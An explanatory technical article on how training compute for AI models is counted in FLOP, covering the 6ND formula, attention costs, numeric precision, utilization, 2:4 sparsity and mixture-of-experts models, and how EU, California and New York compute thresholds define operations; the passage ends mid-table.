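# Counting training FLOPs: how numerical precision and hardware utilization affect declared compute

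## What does a declared training compute figure count, and under which rules?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training an AI model. Developers quote it in their technical reports, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have based thresholds on it. Its main appeal is practical, because a developer can usually estimate it before there is a model to test, from the model's planned size and the amount of data it will learn from. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute has the advantage of combining those two quantities into a single number that is fairly easy to estimate, but it also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up, writes in its *Issue Brief*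 on measuring training compute that it would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities but accepts compute until those are ready.

A declared training compute figure depends on how the developer counts. Two honest engineers can report totals for the same training run that differ by a factor of two or more, because they disagree about how much one operation should count or because they started from different records.

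### Where the operations come from

A large language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers arranged in rectangular grids, or matrices. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another to predict the next token. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how a small change to each parameter would have improved the prediction, again mostly by multiplying matrices. The training software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction of improvement.

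Training repeats this cycle over an enormous amount of text. The largest model among the European Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters and processed 3.3 trillion tokens in training. Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic. The network also performs other steps, such as adding constants and rescaling intermediate values, but the Frontier Model Forum lets developers leave them out if this changes the total by less than 5%.

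Training reduces the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, which is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly a tenth if the developer divides it sensibly between a bigger model and more data. The usual explanation is that a model errs partly because it has too few parameters to represent the patterns in language and partly because it has seen too few examples of them. Adding parameters reduces the first kind of error and adding data reduces the second, each with steadily diminishing returns, and doing either requires more compute. There is no agreed theory of why the curve has exactly this shape, but it has held well enough for developers to use it to plan large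 runs.

The curve describes one training recipe, though. A better recipe reaches the same loss with fewer operations, so even an exact count predicts capability only roughly.

### One multiplication, three counts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers, usually a multiplication or an addition. FLOP is a unit of quantity and FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a unit of speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Writers easily confuse the two because "FLOPS" can stand for either. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update for its clients, uses "FLOPS" for the quantity.

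Suppose a chip has to multiply two matrices of 4096 rows and 4096 columns, a realistic size for one layer of a mid-sized language model. The result has about 16.8 million entries. For each entry the chip multiplies 4096 pairs of numbers and adds up the products. By convention a multiply-and-add counts as two operations, even though the chip performs it as one fused step, so the total is

2 × 4096³ ≈ 1.37 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

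An engineer who counted each fused step as one operation would report half of that.

This sum does not depend on the numeric format, which determines how the chip stores the numbers. BF16, for years the standard format for training, gives each number 16 bits, enough for 65,536 bit patterns. FP8 uses 8 bits and has 256 patterns, and FP4 uses 4 bits and has 16 patterns. Fewer bits mean coarser values, but also smaller circuits and less data to move, so the chip works faster. Its peak throughput, the highest FLOP/s it can reach in theory, therefore depends on the format. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and about 1,979 trillion in FP8. At those speeds the multiplication takes about 139 microseconds in BF16 and 69 in FP8.

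This difference does not affect an analytic count. The engineer derives the total from the model's architecture and the number of training tokens, so the multiplication counts as 1.37 × 10¹¹ FLOP in any numerical format.

A hardware-logged count starts from chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, whatever it computes in that time. The engineer multiplies chip time by peak throughput and then by utilization, the fraction of the peak that the chips reached. With the right peak, this again gives 1.37 × 10¹¹. But an auditor who sees 69 microseconds of chip time and assumes BF16 will get 6.9 × 10¹⁰, half the true number, and nothing in the log of chip time would reveal the mistake.

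In a precision-weighted count, the engineer weights each operation, most simply by its number of bits. With BF16 as the unit, the FP8 multiplication counts as 6.9 × 10¹⁰ operations and an FP4 version as 3.4 × 10¹⁰. The mistaken auditor got the same number, but here the weighting is deliberate.

Utilization can be measured in two ways, because chips often do some of the work twice. The forward pass produces intermediate results, or activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers commonly discard some and recompute them. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts everything the chip executed, including recomputation. A run that recomputes its whole forward pass executes about a third more operations than the mathematics requires. If the engineer uses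 HFU in the hardware formula, the total includes the extra third.

### What the Frontier Model Forum and the Commission ask for

The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whether it runs in 16 bits or 8, and whether it is floating-point or integer, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capabilities. It concedes that the underlying workload may differ with precision, but presents no experiment showing that an 8-bit operation contributes as much to a model as a 16-bit one. It also recommends that developers leave out recomputation because, in its view, repeating a calculation to save memory does not improve the model.

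The Forum lets developers either use a formula based on the architecture, which it considers more precise and often preferable, or multiply chip-days by the chip's peak throughput. It considers the hardware method useful for a first assessment of which models come near a threshold. Its description of that method doesn't mention utilization. Taken literally, the calculation gives an upper bound, the number of operations the chips could have performed if they had run at peak throughout. For a run at 40% utilization, that is two and a half times the real count. The overestimate is harmless for screening but misleading if someone later compares it with an analytic count.

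The European Union's rules have more force. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The European Commission added a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is "general-purpose". Its guidelines include an annex on how providers can work out whether a model exceeds either threshold.

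Providers may choose either method. For the hardware-based one the Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput of one chip and U the average utilization. Whichever method they choose, providers should count all operations "equally, independently of floating-point precision". Recomputed activations are on a list of things that they "need not" include. The Forum says that recomputation *should not* count, and the difference matters a little: two European providers with identical runs could declare figures a third apart, and both would have followed the annex.

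In the provider's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A declaration of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore acceptable if the true number lies between 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows this margin because providers sometimes have to estimate before training has finished, and it expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

A 30% margin is generous for ordinary measurement error but far too small to cover a mix-up of formats. One of the Commission's examples shows how a mix-up could happen. For a language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 50%, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That peak is the BF16 figure, but the example does not name a format. A provider who trained in FP8, measured utilization against the FP8 peak and then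 copied 989 trillion from the example would declare half of the operations performed. That would break the equal-counting rule, and the error would not be visible in the formula. The annex also leaves "GPU utilisation" undefined. A provider who leaves recomputation out would naturally read it as MFU, but many engineers would take it to mean the percentage that monitoring software displays, which measures how much of the time a chip was busy and is a poor guide to how much arithmetic it did.

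The European Commission says its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* will guide how it enforces the AI Act, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, and the download page still carried that date on 1 May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another, but both dates look like slips rather than evidence of a newer version. Mayer Brown reports the same 10²³ threshold and no change to the counting rules.

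Pressure for revision has so far focused on the level of the systemic-risk threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission has a duty to adjust the threshold when technology requires it. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to adjusting the threshold and that tens of models were about to cross it.

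Equal counting also matters for another rule in the same FAQ. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If operations were weighted by bits, a company that fine-tuned an FP8 model in BF16 would reach that threshold with half as many operations as one that stayed in FP8. With equal counting, both would reach it with the same number of operations.

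### What the American statutes leave open

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, contains no counting rules of this kind. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The definitions section defines "model weight" and "property", but not "operation".

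New York now uses the same words, after amending its RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 referred to "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", according to the National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), and also required that the compute had cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended act on 27 March 2026 that follows California's law closely, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test and the "e.g.", so the definition now covers only integer and floating-point operations. That could one day matter for unusual hardware, such as analogue chips that do not handle numbers in either form.

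Under this wording, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training with integers instead of floating-point numbers. This is an improvement on the EU's AI Act, which defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, that definition excludes integer arithmetic but includes copying a floating-point value.

Both states' statutes leave many other counting questions open. Neither says whether a multiply-and-add is one operation or two, which changes the effective threshold by a factor of two. Neither mentions precision, so the plain reading is that FP4 and BF16 operations count equally, but neither forbids a developer from weighting operations by bits. Recomputation is also unclear. The plain reading would count it, contrary to the Forum's advice, because a chip that recomputes an activation performs floating-point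 operations during training. The wording also covers the integer operations that chips constantly perform to track memory addresses, although no engineer would include them. Neither statute specifies a permitted method, a utilization factor or a margin of error.

Developers will probably fill the gaps with the Forum's conventions, since they already use them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims conflict. An analytic count is simple and available before training starts, but it relies on the developer's word about the model's size and data. Outsiders have a better chance of checking chips and hours, but those then have to be converted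 into operations.

### Reading another state's declaration

The same difficulty would be greater between governments. Under an international agreement to limit or report large training runs, a state would have to judge a rival's declared figure without access to the rival's code and with good reason to doubt the figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses the need for standardised estimation methods and the problem of verifying declared and undeclared runs. The report is part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre ordered.

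Imagine a run on 20,000 H100 chips that lasts 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, and assume for simplicity an MFU of 40% in either format.

| Convention | Run in BF16 | Run in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every required operation counts as one | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Operations weighted by bits, with BF16 as the unit | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time multiplied by the format's peak, without utilization | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

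The largest figure is five times the smallest. If the agreement set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, the run in either format would be legal under the first two conventions and illegal under the third. A declaration of 4.1 × 10²⁵ would be accurate for the BF16 run. It would also be accurate for the FP8 run if the declaring state weighted operations by their bit width, even though that run involved twice as many operations.

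Outside evidence would not separate the two cases. A rival might estimate the number of chips from purchases, satellite images or a site's power supply, and the length of the run from how long the site drew that power. Multiplying the two gives chip-hours, which are identical for both runs. To convert chip-hours into a FLOP total comparable with the declaration, the rival needs to know the numeric format, the chip's peak throughput in that format, the utilization, and whether that utilization includes recomputed work. Without these details, it may accept a figure that understates the run by half, or mistake an honest difference in counting rules for cheating.

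## How are operations counted from a model's architecture?

To make an analytic count, an engineer needs the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens the model processes in training, D. The usual rule multiplies them together and then by six:

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this "standard approximation" to compare a dozen open models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A Llama model of the same size that saw 15 trillion tokens comes out at 7.2 × 10²³.

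### Where the six comes from

The parameters in a model's matrices are usually called weights. A layer that turns three numbers into two, for example, has a matrix of six weights. To calculate each output, the chip multiplies each of the three inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass through this layer takes 12 FLOP per token, or two per weight.

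In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the loss would respond to a change in each of the layer's weights and each of its inputs. For each weight, it multiplies the error at one output by one input and adds the product to a running total for the batch, which takes another 12 FLOP across the layer. For the inputs, it multiplies the output errors by the same six weights, which takes 12 FLOP more. The layer below uses these results to calculate its own adjustments. The total for this layer is now 36 FLOP for one token, or six per weight.

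The same reasoning holds for a matrix of any size, so a whole model uses about 2N operations per token in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, applied it to a list of earlier models.

The factor of six applies only to parameters that are being trained. If a developer freezes some of them, for instance to add image recognition to a finished text model, the chip can skip the first of the two backward calculations for the frozen parameters, so Erben and colleagues count four FLOP for each. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N has to be the number of active parameters.

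Because some networks use the same parameter many times for one input, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead of parameters. The two counts are nearly the same in an ordinary language model. Newer designs can also need their own terms in the operation count. For example, *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) adds terms for Mamba-2 layers, which process a sequence without standard attention.

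### Which parameters belong in N

A model begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The table can hold many parameters, but reading a row from it takes no arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the same database, counts the lookup as zero operations. The output step does take arithmetic, because the model multiplies the last layer's output by a matrix of the same size as the table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

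Including lookup tables in the parameter count can considerably inflate the 6ND estimate for a small model. Epoch AI counts the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens by Epoch AI's reckoning, so 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too much. Almost all of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables. In Llama 3.1 405B, the lookup table holds about 2 billion of the 405 billion parameters, so including it changes the result by only half a percent.

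Researchers have not settled on one convention for counting embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because this gave cleaner scaling curves. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's model Chinchilla, included them and counted the embedding lookup as if it were a full matrix multiplication. The two papers also disagreed about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the mismatch in their counts, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) lists the treatment of embeddings among the main reasons for the disagreement. At the scale that regulators care about, the choice of convention hardly affects the total.

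### Long contexts cost extra

The rule also misses some matrix multiplications that involve no parameters. In attention, the step that lets a token use information from earlier tokens, the chip multiplies one set of activations by another. It scores each token against every token in view, then uses the scores to form a weighted sum. Each of these two steps takes 2d FLOP per pair of tokens in each layer, where d is the model's width, the number of values that represent one token.

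With L layers and a context of T tokens, that makes 4LTd per token in the forward pass and 12LTd with the backward pass included. A language model hides later tokens from earlier ones, however, so on average each token sees only half the context. Counting just the pairs that the mathematics requires gives

C ≈ (6N + 6LTd) × D.

Published formulas differ on whether to apply this halving. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 12LTd, while Kaplan and colleagues use the equivalent of 6LTd. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) also gets 6LTd, but only because it makes two simplifications that happen to cancel: it counts only the comparison step and treats every token as visible.

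In a model of standard proportions, N is about 12Ld². Dividing one term by the other shows that attention adds T/12d to the cost of the parameters. It therefore grows with the length of the context and shrinks with the width of the model:

| Context length | Attention's extra cost, width 4,096 | Attention's extra cost, width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 17% | 4% |
| 32,768 tokens | 67% | 17% |
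| 131,072 tokens | 267% | 67% |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 2,133% | 533% |

GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so leaving attention out understated its training operations by about 1.4%. The Frontier Model Forum allows a 5% tolerance for minor operations. Attention reaches 5% at a context of roughly 10,000 tokens in a model of width 16,384 and about 2,500 in a model of width 4,096. When the context is 12 times the width, attention takes as many operations as all the parameters together, so it is a small correction only well below that length. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a practical introduction to compute accounting, uses a looser threshold and treats attention as a small correction for any context shorter than 12 times the width.

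All of this assumes that every token attends to all earlier ones. Sparse attention, which skips some of the pairs, lowers the term.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted twice

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model for anyone to repeat the calculation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The short rule gives

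6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the figure that Meta reports. Erben and colleagues made a more detailed calculation that allows for sequence length and got 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%.

The published architecture explains the gap. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For most of the run, Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that length, attention adds about 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token to the 2.4 × 10¹² that the parameters need. Meta then trained on about 800 billion tokens with longer sequences, of up to 131,072 tokens. At the maximum length, attention adds 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per token.

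| Part of the run | Tokens | Attention FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 8,192 tokens | 14.8 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Sequences of 131,072 tokens | 0.8 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Adding both to the short formula's result gives 4.07 × 10²⁵, which matches the detailed figure to within rounding. About 5% of the tokens account for nearly half of the correction.

This count is still slightly too high. Meta lengthened the context in six stages, so not all of the 800 billion tokens came in full-length sequences. It also blocked attention between unrelated documents that shared a sequence, so an exact count would require the length of every document. Without the halving, the count would be about 4.35 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

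These choices matter little given the European Commission's 30% margin, unless a model is very close to a threshold. They could matter more in a future run that uses longer sequences. If Meta had used sequences of 131,072 tokens throughout, the total would have been about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and 6ND would have missed 40% of it. Erben and colleagues recommend 6ND for most training phases and a more detailed formula for training mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

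### Operations that the formula leaves out

Chips do other work during training that appears in neither term. Whether a compute figure should include this work depends on the figure's purpose. If the purpose is to predict capability, a sensible test is whether a developer with unlimited memory and time would have ended up with a different model by skipping the operation.

Large models train badly without normalization, which rescales the intermediate values in each layer to keep them in a workable range, or without the nonlinear functions between the matrices. But both involve very little arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) broke down the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model, and found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations, normalization 0.17%, and simple steps such as adding constants 0.03%. Normalization's share should be even smaller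 in a wider model, because the number of operations in the matrix multiplications grows with the square of the width, while the number in normalization grows only in proportion to it.

These steps matter for a count based on chip time. In the same measurements, matrix multiplications took only 61% of the running time, because the other operations spend most of theirs waiting for data from memory. The timings come from an older chip and unoptimized software, so the exact split will differ in a modern run, but an engineer who equated time with arithmetic would badly miscount the operations in either case.

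The optimizer, the software that adjusts the parameters, is even more clearly necessary, since the model would learn nothing without it. But it runs only once per batch, and Llama's batches grew to 16 million tokens. If the optimizer needs 20 operations per parameter each time, it adds about one part in five million to the forward and backward passes, which need 6 × 16 million, or 96 million, operations per parameter.

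Recomputed activations are the only large omission from the count. They are left out because recomputing them saves memory but only gives the chip the same numbers again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per token from 6N to 8N. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows that most of this recomputation is avoidable. Its method recomputes only the parts of attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic, which adds 2.7% to the operations for GPT-3 and 1.6% for the larger MT-NLG. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations.

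Recomputation improves models indirectly by freeing memory for more parameters, but the formula already counts those parameters in N. Counting recomputation as well would make an inefficient run look more capable than an efficient one that produced the same model.

Some recomputation is harder to see because it happens inside the software routine that performs attention. In the routine that *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) describes, the backward pass takes 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass instead of twice as many, and the difference is recomputation. Attention therefore takes a sixth more operations than the formula gives. At Llama's shorter context length, a routine like this would add about 0.7% to the total.

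The extra steps in low-precision training are harder to classify. Software has to rescale numbers to fit the narrow range of FP8 or FP4 before a chip can multiply them, and FP4 recipes may also mix neighbouring values together to limit the effect of a single extreme one. Since the purpose of the count is to compare runs in different formats, it seems more consistent to leave these steps out. They add capability in one sense, because the low-precision model would be worse without them, but they mostly recover accuracy that the format would otherwise lose, and a developer training in BF16 would not need them.

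Mixing and rescaling values add little to the operation count. If the software mixes values in blocks of 16, each value takes part in 16 multiply-and-adds, or 32 FLOP. In the multiplication that follows, with a matrix that has 16,384 outputs, each value takes part in 16,384 multiply-and-adds. The mixing therefore adds about 0.1% to the operations in that multiplication, and rescaling needs only a few operations per value.

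### The same count on any chip and in any format

Neither formula includes the chip, its speed or the hours it ran. The paper on activation recomputation accordingly describes a model's required operations as "hardware and implementation independent". Meta noticed that Llama's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat, which changed the chip-hours but not 6ND. A badly organized run has lower utilization and takes longer, but it requires the same multiplications. If a machine fails and the developer repeats work from the last saved copy, the repeated tokens are not counted in D.

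Two engineers who agree on the architecture, the token count and the treatment of attention should therefore get the same answer, whatever chips they plan to use. Different ways of counting from the architecture tend to give similar totals. For six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, the Chinchilla paper's item-by-item count is between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Its more careful method also raised an earlier published figure from 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to 6.3 × 10²³, an increase of 9%.

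The analytic count also has no term for numeric format, so it counts operations equally at every precision. Epoch AI likewise applies no multiplier for precision in its database. A reader who sees only the total therefore cannot tell whether the developer did the arithmetic in 16 bits or 4. If the coarser format made the model worse, two runs with the same total could produce models with different capabilities.

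In BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit weights, multiplying by a weight only means adding or subtracting a number. Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula for such a model could fall from 6ND to 0.16ND, which they get by dividing six by BitNet's advantage in energy use, about 38 to 1. But an addition still counts as one operation, however little energy it takes, so removing every multiplication would at most halve the count, to about 3ND. The smaller figure is in effect a count weighted by energy, which conflicts with the same report's advice to count all operations equally.

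### Easy to plan, hard to check

A developer can choose N and D first and calculate the total from them. Meta instead started from a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used small experiments to estimate how best to divide it between parameters and training tokens. The experiments suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. A total calculated before training is accurate only if the run goes to plan. A developer can stop early, add data or lengthen the context, but each of these changes the count predictably.

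Outsiders may lack the numbers they need to count operations. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens, D, may not be included, and halving D in a declaration halves the declared compute. For a closed model, both numbers may be secret. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation, partly because developers may regard architecture and dataset size as proprietary but usually consider utilization less sensitive. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually force it to guess the utilization. These recommendations are compatible because Epoch AI mostly works from published information, whereas a regulator has to ask developers for information they haven't published.

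A regulator would need more than two numbers to check an analytic count properly. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers document a separate formula for each training phase, along with the sequence lengths and which parameters are in use. They also suggest that profilers, which count operations from a model's code, could simplify the work. Epoch AI is more sceptical because it found that profilers can miscount badly and miss operations that their programmers did not include. Some profilers also count a multiply-and-add as one operation.

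When none of this information is available, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. It warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to performance, because they already assume that relationship. For the same reason, a regulator could not use them to check whether a declared count was honest. A better training recipe and an understated token count would both make a model score higher than its declared compute predicts.

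## How does sparsity change the count?

The formula in the previous section assumes that the chip uses every weight for every token and that each token attends to all earlier ones. Engineers use "sparsity" for three different techniques that skip part of this work. In 2:4 sparsity, half the weights in a matrix are zero and the chip skips them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Sparse attention compares each token with only part of the preceding text.

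Different kinds of sparsity reduce the FLOP count by very different amounts. 2:4 sparsity can at most halve it. A mixture of experts can cut it to a tenth or less of what the model's total size suggests. Sparse attention reduces it significantly only when the context is long.

### A peak that includes skipped work

A 2:4 matrix has two zeros in every group of four consecutive weights. If a group is 0.9, 0, 0, −0.4, the chip stores the two non-zero values with a few bits that record their positions. It then picks out the two matching inputs and performs two multiplications instead of four. Zeros in arbitrary places would not help. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chip without hardware built for the pattern multiplies by the zeros. Nvidia's chips have had such hardware since the A100 generation, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) lists AMD and Meta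 chips that also support the pattern.

Since the chip skips half the multiplications, it can in theory finish a matrix multiplication of a given size in half the time. A datasheet can therefore list a second peak, twice the ordinary "dense" one. For the H100 in BF16, the dense peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s and the doubled one is about 1,979 trillion. The doubled figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, although the chip does not multiply any faster.

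An engineer who uses the doubled peak for an ordinary run will double the count. Suppose a developer trains a dense model in BF16 on 8,000 H100s for 30 days, at an MFU of 40%:

| Peak used | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.07 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sparse | 2.07 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The true figure is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the mistaken one exceeds it by far more than the Commission's 30% margin allows. The engineer could just as easily undercount. Measuring utilization against the sparse peak gives 20%, and multiplying that by the dense peak gives half the true count.

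A reader may not be able to spot the mistake from the number alone, because 1,979 trillion FLOP/s is also the H100's dense peak in FP8. The reader needs to know both the format and whether the figure assumes sparsity. Erben and colleagues put the H100's 16-bit peak at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a 16-bit figure near 2 × 10¹⁵ almost certainly assumes sparsity.

Real programs rarely reach the doubled speed. Madhyastha and colleagues measured speedups of 1.4 to 1.5 times on large matrices. On Nvidia's newer B200, *SpenseGPT* found speedups of up to two times when the chip processed many tokens at once, but sometimes a slowdown when it processed few. In *Mind the Approximation* (2026), the 2:4 version of a small image-recognition model ran at 0.8 times the dense speed on an A100 and half the dense speed on an H100.

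### Pretraining with 2:4 sparsity

Training a model with 2:4 sparsity is harder than running a trained one with it, because the weights keep changing. The software has to keep choosing which two weights in each group of four to use, and the choice can flip back and forth. The forward and backward passes also read the same matrix in different directions. *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the 90 patterns that have two non-zero weights in every row and every column of a 4 × 4 block.

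Even then, the weights appear in only two of the three multiplications in a training step. The third multiplies output errors by inputs to work out how each weight should change, so to make it sparse, the software has to set half of the errors to zero. The step then takes three FLOP per weight instead of six, or four if the software leaves the third multiplication dense. Halving N in 6ND undercounts that last case by a quarter.

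Hu and colleagues made all three multiplications sparse, but only in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a standard model's parameters. They returned to dense training for the last sixth of the run. The resulting count is about 4.3ND, down from 6ND, and the measured speedup was 1.18 to 1.21 times.

The resulting models did about as well as dense ones on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but their loss on text held out from training was higher. The gap grew with model size, from 0.045 at 124 million parameters to 0.090 at 1.6 billion. The largest sparse model ended with a loss of 2.489, hardly better than the 2.493 of a dense model half its size.

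The same paper also reports a control for BERT, a dense version with feed-forward layers half as wide, which removes as many operations as 2:4 sparsity does. It averaged 77.9 on GLUE, against 77.7 for two earlier 2:4 methods, a difference within the noise. The new method scored 79.6 and the full dense model 79.8. With a good method, an operation in a 2:4 model may be worth somewhat more than one in a smaller dense model, but the earlier methods gave no advantage.

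Madhyastha and colleagues at Meta trained larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They combined 2:4 weights with a second method that skips most of the feed-forward layers' intermediate values. When the smaller model trained this way for all 60,000 steps, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 0.527 to 0.508. With 30,000 sparse steps followed by 30,000 dense ones, the score recovered fully. The larger model also matched its dense baseline, but it needed 38,000 dense steps after only 10,000 sparse ones.

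The paper gives speedups of 1.35 and 1.39 times for the two models, estimated from tests on single matrices. The 1.39 figure is hard to believe. If the dense baseline also took 48,000 steps, the speedup could not exceed 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time.

Developers can also gain speed more easily by using fewer bits. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) tested both approaches on finished models (inference) and found that adding 2:4 sparsity was slower and less accurate than moving to the next lower precision, as long as the chip offered one. Retraining could repair some of the damage, but the model's text prediction recovered long before its reasoning. These results cover inference, but developers face the same choice in pretraining. For now, the doubled peak probably causes conversion errors more often than it applies to real training runs.

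### Active parameters in a mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no computation for that token in either the forward or the backward pass. The count therefore has to use the active parameters, which include the selected experts and everything that processes every token, such as the attention layers. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that adding more experts to choose from barely changes the amount of computation but takes up memory.

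NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters in total and 55 billion active, which the company pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in FP4. In each mixture-of-experts layer the router picks 22 of 512 experts. That is about 4% of them, but the active share of all parameters is 10% because the rest of the network is always in use. The count is

6 × 5.5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

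Counting total instead of active parameters would give 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the correct figure, and would put the pretraining run above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Later training stages also count toward the threshold, but to reach it they would have to add more than half as many operations as pretraining used.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Count with active parameters | Count with total parameters |
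|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

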